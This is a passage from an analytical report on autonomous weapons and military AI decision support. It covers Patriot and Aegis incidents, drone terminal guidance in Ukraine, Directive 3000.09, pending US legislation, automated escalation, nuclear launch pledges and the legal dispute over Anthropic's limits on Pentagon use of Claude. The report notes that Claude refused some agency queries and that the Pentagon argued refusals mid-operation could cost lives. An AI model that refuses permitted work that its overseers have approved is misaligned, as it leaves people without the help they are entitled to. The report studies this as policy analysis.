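CSET's comparison is useful, but it does not show that the Navy's design would have prevented the Army's mistakes. Patriot batteries sat beneath some of the busiest military airspace in the world and had to stop ballistic missiles, whereas Aegis ships often operate in emptier seas. The Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, and her captain decided to fire. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, apparently mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. Doctrine statements make a crew think about when automatic fire is sensible, but they don't help much when officers misidentify an aircraft.

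### Limits set before launch

When there is no time to judge each shot, a person can still control what the weapon may shoot at, where and for how long. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed limits of this kind as well as prohibitions.

A drone that circles over an area and attacks rocket launchers may mistake civilian lorries for launchers. The expected number of these mistakes depends on how many lorries it sees and how often its software confuses them. For illustration, a drone might search 100 square kilometres with two lorries per square kilometre and mistake one lorry in 200 for a launcher. On average, it would find one false target. If its commander restricted it to 10 square kilometres, the average would fall to 0.1. Over a desert with one lorry per 50 square kilometres, it would be 0.01 even for the full area. Whether using the same software is reasonable or reckless can therefore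 depend on the place.

Some targets are easier to recognise than others. A drone that attacks only a known air-defence radar, identified by its signal, has a simpler task than one that looks for armed men. But an enemy can put a radar on a hospital roof, and the signal would be the same. Somebody therefore has to check what surrounds the target before launch, and the drone's mission has to end before that check is out of date.

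A time limit is one way to keep a weapon within what its commander knew. In Just Security's hypothetical case, discussed earlier, tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before a swarm reaches them. At 30 km/h they could be anywhere within 10 km, a circle of 314 square kilometres. The commander may have looked carefully at the original position but is unlikely to have checked the whole circle for villages. Under a strict limit, the drones would return without attacking, and the tanks would escape.

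Capping the number of attacks limits the damage from an unforeseen error. A cap matters more for machines than for people because many copies of the same program can make the same mistake within an hour, whereas human crews tend to make different ones.

Weapons also need a way to stop. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Modern weapons can carry a timer that disarms or destroys them, or an operator can recall them by radio. But jamming, one of the main reasons for delegating decisions to weapons, also blocks a recall. Designers can make a weapon stop unless it keeps receiving permission, though an enemy could then stop it by jamming the signal. A short timer that needs no signal is harder to defeat.

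These limits do little good if the weapon breaches them in bad weather or under attack, so armed forces have to test it in such conditions. Testing for rare failures takes a long time. If a weapon completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and an enemy will look for conditions the trials did not cover.

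### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine now fly the last part of an attack without a pilot. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, wrote in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones did not reach their targets. Jamming is worst close to the target, and hills or buildings often block the signal when the drone drops low.

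With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then keeps the target in the centre of the camera's view and steers the drone into it, even if the video cuts out. In a 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation of this kind can raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. On average, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a rate of 15 per cent, and between one and two at 75 per cent.

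Those figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled comparison. Units that receive the new equipment may also have better pilots, and a hit does not always destroy an armoured vehicle. Still, a large improvement is believable, because a pilot who loses the picture 300 metres from a tank can do nothing.

The pilot still chooses the target and decides whether it is worth attacking. By the US definition, this makes the drone semi-autonomous. But the pilot may lose the chance to change their mind. If a drone locks on from 500 metres and flies at 30 metres per second, it takes about 17 seconds to arrive. In that time a family could walk in front of the vehicle, or its crew could get out with their hands up. Many pilots could break off the attack if the link still worked, but not if it was jammed. The software may also lose track of the vehicle behind smoke and lock on to another one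 nearby that nobody chose.

Developers also want software to find the targets. Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting in Ukraine catches less than half of targets, which suggests that finding a target is much harder than following one a pilot has already found. High hit rates for terminal guidance are therefore weak evidence that drones are ready to find and attack targets on their own.

### Directive 3000.09

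The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on such weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2024) notes that the directive restricts autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them. Some missile defences already count as autonomous weapons.

The central rule of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A commander can do this by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and by determining that the use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The rule does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each shot. Crews must be trained in the weapon's limits and have displays that a trained operator can readily understand. This standard is much weaker than the meaningful human control that many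 campaigners want.

The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Developers must test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

The Department of Defense also requires senior officials to approve some weapons, in addition to its usual reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve these weapons before formal development. The vice chairman, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must then approve them before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military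 need, but a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Lawfare counts that law among several safety measures passed alongside a strong push for military AI.

The exemptions cover much of what armed forces use now. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone with terminal guidance, do not need the senior review. The same drone would generally need it if a software update let it look for its own targets after losing its link. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they are meant to hit equipment and not people. That is sensible for a gun that shoots at missiles, but the Patriots of 2003 were also meant to hit missiles, and they shot down crewed aircraft that had been misidentified as missiles.

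Beyond those exemptions, the directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed systems, or programs that only recommend targets.

### An overdue revision

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order also calls for a classified annex. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one that is public. The Pentagon must by law tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so members of Congress could know of a revision before the public does.

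The White House wants the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and elsewhere asks for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition even if an operator stopped it only after its first wrong attack. The order neither repeats the existing standard of human judgement over force nor directs the Pentagon to drop it.

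Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later with questions about friendly fire, civilian harm and testing. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. This seems plausible because the enemy would only have to find one input that makes the weapon fire at the wrong thing, rather than beat it in battle.

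Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the directive was written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to want them. The 2003 crews wanted them too, but they didn't know how unreliable their equipment was in the conditions they faced.

Some Pentagon AI projects appear not to follow softer guidance closely. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep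 monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, so they have less force than the directive. But if a project team does not know whether anyone will monitor its system, the military may not notice when the system starts to fail in new conditions.

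### AI that starts the action

The April 2026 targeting doctrine goes further than the directive because it describes a future in which AI initiates actions, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The description is in a chapter on the future of targeting and does not authorise any weapon. "Actions" is also a broad word that covers both turning a drone's camera towards a suspicious lorry, which few people would object to, and launching a missile at the lorry.

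The same document warns forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix says automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use. According to NDTV, the doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multiyear process, so they may not be a response to the Iran war.

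When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Another official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities.

Taken literally, the second claim is wrong. The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, and Phalanx and Patriot have had automatic modes for decades. The statements make sense if "in the loop" means that a person decided to switch the weapon on, or if "AI" excludes older automated defences. But a reader would probably take them to mean that a person approves each attack, which the Pentagon has not promised.

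### What Congress has done

Congress had not settled the question by early December 2026. Both chambers were working on the annual defence authorisation bill, and their versions treated AI differently.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a bill that would write the directive's standard and review process into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind each target. It would create a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the bill also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

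The bill's record-keeping provisions may be more valuable than its general standard of human judgement, since NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what such judgement would look like. A log of what the weapon detected would at least let investigators establish why it fired. Records of near misses would also be useful. If a Patriot tracks a friendly jet as a missile but nobody fires, the Army can fix the fault before anyone dies.

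Testing is a weak point in the plan. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Section 917 of the bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command, whose purpose is to build up autonomous forces, would then help decide whether their weapons pass.

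Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would prevent the military from eliminating human involvement in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The extension would address the gap around target recommendations, which matters more to current operations than fully autonomous weapons do.

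The Senate failed on 14 July to get enough votes to begin debate on its bill, and the House passed its own on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in November, and both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Jack Reed, a Democrat who co-wrote the text on which the Senate's AI rules are based, is in line to chair the Senate committee when his party takes control in January, so the rules could return next year even if this year's bill fails.

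The Pentagon is building the forces the rules would govern. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and officials aim to establish it by October 2027. A December memo set out plans to name its leader by early January, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts that Congress will back the command in the defence bill.

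### When both sides automate

A firing rule that is sensible for one side can be dangerous in combination with the other side's rule. Suppose the warship in the strait fires automatically at any drone that comes within 5 km, and the coastal state has a shore battery that fires automatically at any ship that launches a missile towards its coast. The wind blows a surveillance drone off course and into the ship's range. The ship fires at it, the battery classifies the interceptor as an attack and fires at the ship, and the ship's software presents the battery to the crew as a target. Within two minutes, two governments that wanted to avoid fighting in the strait are exchanging missiles. Neither side could have found the problem in testing, because neither knew the other's rule.

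Writers on the subject often compare this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and exchanges tightened the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. The comparison helps explain the mechanism, but governments cannot reverse the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade, and no authority can halt both sides in a war.

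There is little evidence from actual conflicts. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, ran a wargame about a crisis in East Asia. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), they concluded that the speed of autonomous systems could lead to unintended escalation, and that machines might be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals. One game with invented technology can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

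Automation can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them. This made it easier for Israel to limit its response, because its leaders faced much less pressure to hit back hard than if more had got through.

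That suggests a useful distinction between stopping a weapon and attacking whoever launched it. A ship could intercept a missile automatically but need an officer's order to fire at the shore battery that launched it. This keeps most of the protection, since the crew usually has less time to respond to an incoming missile than to its launcher. Some danger remains, because the shore battery in the example mistook a defensive shot for an attack, and a launcher left alone can fire again.

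A limit on the number of automatic shots, after which the weapon waits for a person, would work like trading halts on stock exchanges. It is a good idea for attacks on launchers but a bad one for missile defence, because an enemy who knew that a ship's defences paused after 20 shots could send 20 cheap drones followed by a missile.

Other safeguards require both sides to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing one another, and some researchers have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Governments could keep armed drones a certain distance apart, or explain publicly how their uncrewed vessels behave when someone approaches. Governments will not reveal the exact conditions in which a weapon fires, since an enemy could exploit that information, but the shore battery's crew would only have needed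 to know that the ship shoots at drones. Leaders also need a hotline that works within minutes, and people at each end who can order their own side's weapons to stop.

The Senate bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Neither rule would have helped Petrov much, because his computer only issued warnings.

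## Keeping commanders' judgement in decision-support systems

The House committee's proposal to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning would apply rules written for weapons to software that gives advice. Some of those rules, such as a commander's limits on where a weapon searches and how often it fires, have no obvious equivalent for software that doesn't fire weapons. Planning software selects what a person sees before that person makes the final choice.

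Suppose the software on the warship tracks 300 vessels in the strait and displays the 12 it ranks as most threatening. A fishing boat that is quietly dropping mines moves slowly, keeps its distance and ranks 140th. If inspectors examine only the officer's decisions about the 12, they may find every one sound. Oversight therefore has to cover how the software selects vessels as well as what the officer decides about them. The crew could have the software add five vessels to each list, drawn at random from the other 288. Those five would include the minelayer less than 2 per cent of the time, so this would probably not protect the ship that day, but over many lists it would show whether the ranking regularly missed threats.

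### Measures against particular failures

Showing the source and date of every record is the easiest measure to implement, and it addresses stale and duplicated intelligence. The date should be when someone last observed the site, because a file saved last week may contain a ten-year-old picture. The source shows when two reports came from the same informant. Dates are easy to ignore, as commanders reportedly ignored the alerts before the Minab strike. The software could instead keep a building off the target list until someone enters a recent observation, with a much shorter age limit for a rocket launcher than for a bridge.

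Stated uncertainty keeps officers from treating a guess as a measurement, but a single number does not show the source of the uncertainty. A score of 60 per cent could mean that the vehicle looks equally like two types that are well represented in the training data, or that it resembles nothing in that data. Another photograph might settle the first case, but in the second the score means very little. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, suggests measuring how often a model's input falls outside its training data. He also points out that relevant new information can widen the range of reasonable estimates, as when a second informant contradicts the first. A display whose confidence score always rises as reports arrive is therefore suspect.

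The crew of the Vincennes and the strike cell in Kabul both held on to one explanation for too long. Software could show commanders at least two explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them. Intelligence agencies already have a manual version of this, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list possible explanations and mark which ones each piece of evidence contradicts. In a 2019 experiment, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it increased inconsistency and error. The analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps. Software could enforce the steps, but nobody knows whether that would help.

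Independent checks guard against errors that reviewers share. A checker should start from different evidence and reach a view before seeing the software's answer. When a small staff has no other evidence, the screen should at least show that the evidence for the target comes from one source.

When several people review a target, each may assume that another has checked it properly. Giving one named person the power to stop the process addresses this, and it also allows doubts that would otherwise have no effect to be acted on. If the officer on the USS Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight had been able to halt the engagement, the captain would have had to overrule him openly. This power does little good if one officer has to review 1,000 targets, or if their promotion depends on the number of strikes.

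A limit on approvals per hour addresses haste. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the software could accept at most six approvals an hour from each reviewer, with no limit on rejections. A commander who wanted to go faster would have to find more reviewers, so the number of people needed for that pace would be clear before the attack. The limit would not ensure careful reviews, since a reviewer could approve six targets in a minute and wait for the next hour. It would also need an exemption for units under attack.

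Logs let investigators establish what went wrong. Without Aegis's recordings, Fogarty's inquiry could not have shown that the Airbus was climbing. Logs need to record what the officer saw, which options the software left out, which version of the software was running and every question anyone asked it. Logs of a language model's stated reasons are less useful, because those reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

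After-action reviews are meant to keep a staff from repeating mistakes. But the military's first account of the Kabul strike stood until reporters disproved it, and reporters do not investigate most strikes. Reviewers should therefore examine a random sample of strikes that seemed to succeed, along with rejected targets. They should judge each decision by what the staff knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

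No armed force appears to have published a trial of all these measures together, or of approval limits on their own. A trial could use planted errors, as suggested earlier for testing Maven, with several staffs working through the same files under different measures. The organisers would count the bad targets each staff approved, the good ones it rejected and the time it took. They would need all three numbers because each measure takes time, and counting only the errors caught would overstate the measures' benefit.

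### Why a good record cannot validate a plan

Pfaff accepts that past performance is a reasonable basis for trusting some military software. He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Deciding whether a photograph shows a tank is a puzzle, because there is a right answer and a person can check it by looking at the picture. What the enemy intends to do with the tank is a mystery that more data may not resolve.

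Staff must choose a plan before they know its outcome, and even the outcome does not show whether the plan was good. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed because of luck or a false pattern. Assessments of enemy intent have a further problem, because acting on them can change what the enemy does. If software predicts an attack, the commander sends reinforcements and no attack comes, the prediction may have been wrong or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy.

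One success is weak evidence that a planning system is good, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a good system's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and a poor one's 40 per cent, and a headquarters considers it equally likely that it has either. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the good system by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After one success, the headquarters can be only 60 per cent sure that its system is the good one. To be 95 per cent sure, it needs eight more successes than failures. A good system would take 40 campaigns on average to reach that margin, and no headquarters fights that many, let alone that many similar ones.

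A system can also score well for the wrong reasons. Pfaff cites a well-known image classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background. Researchers had deliberately trained it with that flaw to see whether people would notice, so the example shows that such flaws are possible but not how common they are. A planning system with a similar flaw might do well in every exercise held on the same training ground and then fail abroad.

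### Pfaff's three kinds of fit

Pfaff would instead judge people, software, data and procedures together, by how well they suit the environment they work in. He calls this fit, by analogy with an animal whose senses are imperfect but good enough for where it lives. His main example is a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. Software identifies them as too spread out for a defence but too irregularly placed for an attack. Soldiers suspect either a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences, and look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one or the other.

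Representational fit is how well the system shows the situation. The metrics include accuracy at a useful level of detail, honest display of uncertainty, and whether people understand the situation better after using the system. Pfaff also counts survivability, since a headquarters that transmits large amounts of data can reveal its position. For anomalies like the odd spacing, he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that set off an alarm:

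$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The illustrative detector described earlier had a precision of 15 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent, so its F1 score would be about 0.26 out of 1, despite its 95 per cent accuracy.

Inferential fit is how well the system helps people form and compare explanations. Staff would list explanations for the spacing, including that it means nothing, and score how much of the evidence each one explains, leaves unexplained or contradicts. They would then check each explanation against what they know from other levels. For example, a feint might explain the spacing perfectly but make no sense if the enemy lacks the fuel to attack elsewhere. Finally, they would ask whether the best explanation is strong enough to act on, given the risk the commander will accept.

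Adaptive fit is whether decisions improve with feedback. Staff would rescore every metric in each targeting cycle and watch the trend. They would also look for harmful side effects, which can occur even when each action succeeds. Pfaff retells the story of the Natufians, prehistoric hunters who took only male gazelles, largest first. They brought back meat each time, but the smaller males that remained fathered smaller offspring, until the herd could no longer feed the hunters. A targeting staff that kills the most visible commanders every week may similarly leave the enemy with commanders who are harder to find.

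Pfaff proposes the metrics but reports no test of them. One measure he adopts, cognitive resonance, could do harm because it rises as a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Software that labelled the Iranian airliner an F-14 would have scored highly on it with the crew of the Vincennes. A developer who trained a system to score well on resonance would be training it to recommend what soldiers already prefer or expect, even though Pfaff wants soldiers to challenge the software's recommendations.

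He also treats output that enabled good decisions as clear evidence of fit, and he expects a chosen action to achieve its goal. He is therefore partly relying on results, which he rejects doing elsewhere. Inferential fit is the most useful of the three because staff can score an explanation before anyone acts on it, and outside judges can repeat the scoring. But it closely resembles the method that did poorly in the trial with intelligence analysts, so armed forces should test it before they adopt it.

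### Following a plan nobody can explain

In the War on the Rocks essay *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that commanders should sometimes follow AI strategies they do not understand. They expect advanced systems to find strategies that people would miss, and they expect the most original ones to be the hardest to explain. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. An army that rejected every such move could lose to one that accepted them. The essay also cites a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down because they kept questioning the AI's logic.

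Commanders cannot always be required to explain a judgement before acting on it. Experienced fire commanders often cannot say why they pulled a crew out of a building, and few people would argue that they should have waited until they could.

Hill and Blair propose replacing explanations with cross-checks modelled on artillery, where a battery fires only if separate calculations of the firing data agree. Several independently built AI systems would analyse the same problem. The plan would go to the commander if they agreed, and a person would investigate if they did not.

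Their leading historical example is Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant marched his army away from its supply lines and between two enemy forces, against the advice of William Tecumseh Sherman, and captured the city. But Grant could explain his plan, and in his memoirs he recalls telling Sherman that pulling back to start again from a secure base would look like a retreat and discourage a public already tired of the war. Sherman understood the argument but disagreed. He also knew Grant, could question him, and could see that Grant would share the danger. Pfaff, who discusses the same example, suggests that the plan may have been more a gamble made under political pressure than a brilliant strategy.

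The proposed cross-check would probably have stopped Grant's Vicksburg plan. He and Sherman disagreed about it, so it would have gone to someone else for a decision. Abraham Lincoln, an obvious choice to make that decision, wrote to Grant after the victory that he had feared part of the manoeuvre was a mistake. Requiring agreement favours plans that most planners would think of over original ones. The method works for artillery because two crews are calculating the same quantity, and it would work for fuel, timing and missile ranges.

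A commander can reasonably act on an unexplained recommendation when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. If software advises sending a drone to look at an apparently empty hillside, the worst likely result is a wasted flight. For a larger operation, the commander could ask what should happen in the first two days if the plan is working, and turn back if it does not happen. Grant's army could not easily have turned back after it crossed the Mississippi, so a confidence score from software would not have been enough reason to cross.

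### Advice on going to war

Governments get even less practice at deciding whether to go to war than generals get at planning campaigns. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out that a state decides to use force many times during a war but decides to enter it only once. Each war usually involves a new enemy, so developers have few past cases to train a system on, and those may not apply. Leaders often cannot specify what they want from the system beyond good advice. The paper also argues that nobody can prove afterwards that the advice was wrong, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

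The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by its supposed stocks of chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found none. Nobody can say how history would have gone without the invasion, but its main factual premise was wrong. A system that advises on war should therefore list the facts and predictions behind its advice separately, such as "the neighbour will mobilise within ten days". Officials can check some of these before they act and others soon afterwards.

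Müller and colleagues focus on integrators, the people who fit a system into an institution and stand between its developers and its users. In 1942, American codebreakers confirmed that the Japanese codeword AF meant Midway by having the island broadcast a false report of a water shortage. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame this on poor training among the code's users, though the Americans had also broken much of the code itself. An integrator's job would include noticing such habits among users.

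Integrators have little power over a president or a general, who can overrule or dismiss them. They cannot test a screen layout on thousands of users if only a handful of people will ever use it. The paper recommends compulsory training, higher status for integrators and ten "pillars" of good practice, from defining the system's purpose to planning for an emergency shutdown. It describes the pillars as tried and tested in industry, research and teaching, but it reports no trial with leaders making decisions about war.

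A leader who has already chosen war can also misuse an AI adviser that works perfectly. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the leader could keep asking until an answer supported the decision. Someone outside the leader's office could detect this if they had access to a log of every question.

### Promises about nuclear launch

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision. These are political statements, and other states cannot verify them.

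US law adds a little to the American promise. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The section also covers how the weapons function and how orders are checked to be genuine. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses a view without creating an enforceable duty. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither that bill nor the similar ban in the Senate's defence bill has become law.

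AI is more likely to enter nuclear command at stages well before the launch order. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools (*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*). Encode, which helped develop section 1638, reads the provision as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final decision (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). A pledge of human control over launch would therefore be fully satisfied if a president gave the order in person, even with ten minutes to respond to a warning that AI rated 98 per cent certain and a choice of three retaliation plans that AI had ranked.

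Because real attacks are rare, such a warning is less trustworthy than it looks. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and a real attack comes once every thousand years. Only about one alarm in 100 would then be real, whatever confidence the screen displayed. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, but nobody can say how much more likely.

The United States guards against false alarms by looking for confirmation from two physically different types of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. Petrov also knew that no radar had confirmed what his satellites reported. If software merges the two streams and gives officers a single conclusion, they can no longer see whether the sensors agreed. A useful addition to the existing pledges would be a commitment to show a person each sensor's readings separately.

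The 2022 commitment covers actions that inform the president's decision, so it is broader than the agreement with China. But it does not specify which actions are critical, and a human in the loop can still pass on a machine's conclusion without checking it. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls a legal requirement for a human in the loop "essential but insufficient", partly because AI can leave less time for a decision and encourage automation bias.

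Governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. In their 2025 paper *Out of the Loop*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that a nuclear threat is more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader who made the threat could no longer back down. They tested the idea in survey experiments with members of the British Parliament and public, using a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia. Automating the threat could make respondents find it more credible and become more willing to give way. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that such a system would be extremely dangerous.

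Survey answers are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave, and a real enemy would first have to believe the system existed. The finding still matters because it gives a reckless government a reason to break its promise. It is also a reason not to rely on voluntary pledges, since a government would be most tempted to automate in the crisis the pledge was meant for.

### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

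Companies can also limit how armed forces use their software. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand to remove its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

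The Pentagon mainly argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon told the court about an agency whose researchers had put questions to Claude and met refusals, and about a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

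Anthropic argued that it had no hostile intent, that the Pentagon had less drastic options, and that Hegseth was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. In August a federal judge in California agreed that the supply chain risk designation under one of the laws was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person". The majority found that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. They also found that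 the order was issued because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

Both rulings remain in force, so the California injunction protects Anthropic from one designation while the Pentagon can still exclude it under the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to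 rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both have reasonable arguments about oversight. A commander needs to know before an operation what the software will and will not do, and voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. But a company knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and refusing to sell a product for a particular use is very different from sabotaging it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Pentagon could now use the same designation against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

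A supplier's limits are also an unreliable form of control. The company cannot monitor what happens on a classified network, and the customer can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon reportedly did within months. The two disputed restrictions would also have changed little about targeting, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons allows the work Claude reportedly did inside Maven as long as a person approves the strike.

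## Whether law and morality require a human decision

More reliable models would answer part of Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews attack the wrong people 20 times in 1,000 attacks and a machine does so 10 times. Anyone who still wants a person to decide has to justify the 10 extra mistakes. Some lawyers argue that the law of war requires human judgement, and some philosophers say that killing without it is wrong however accurate the machine is.

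### The rules for an attack

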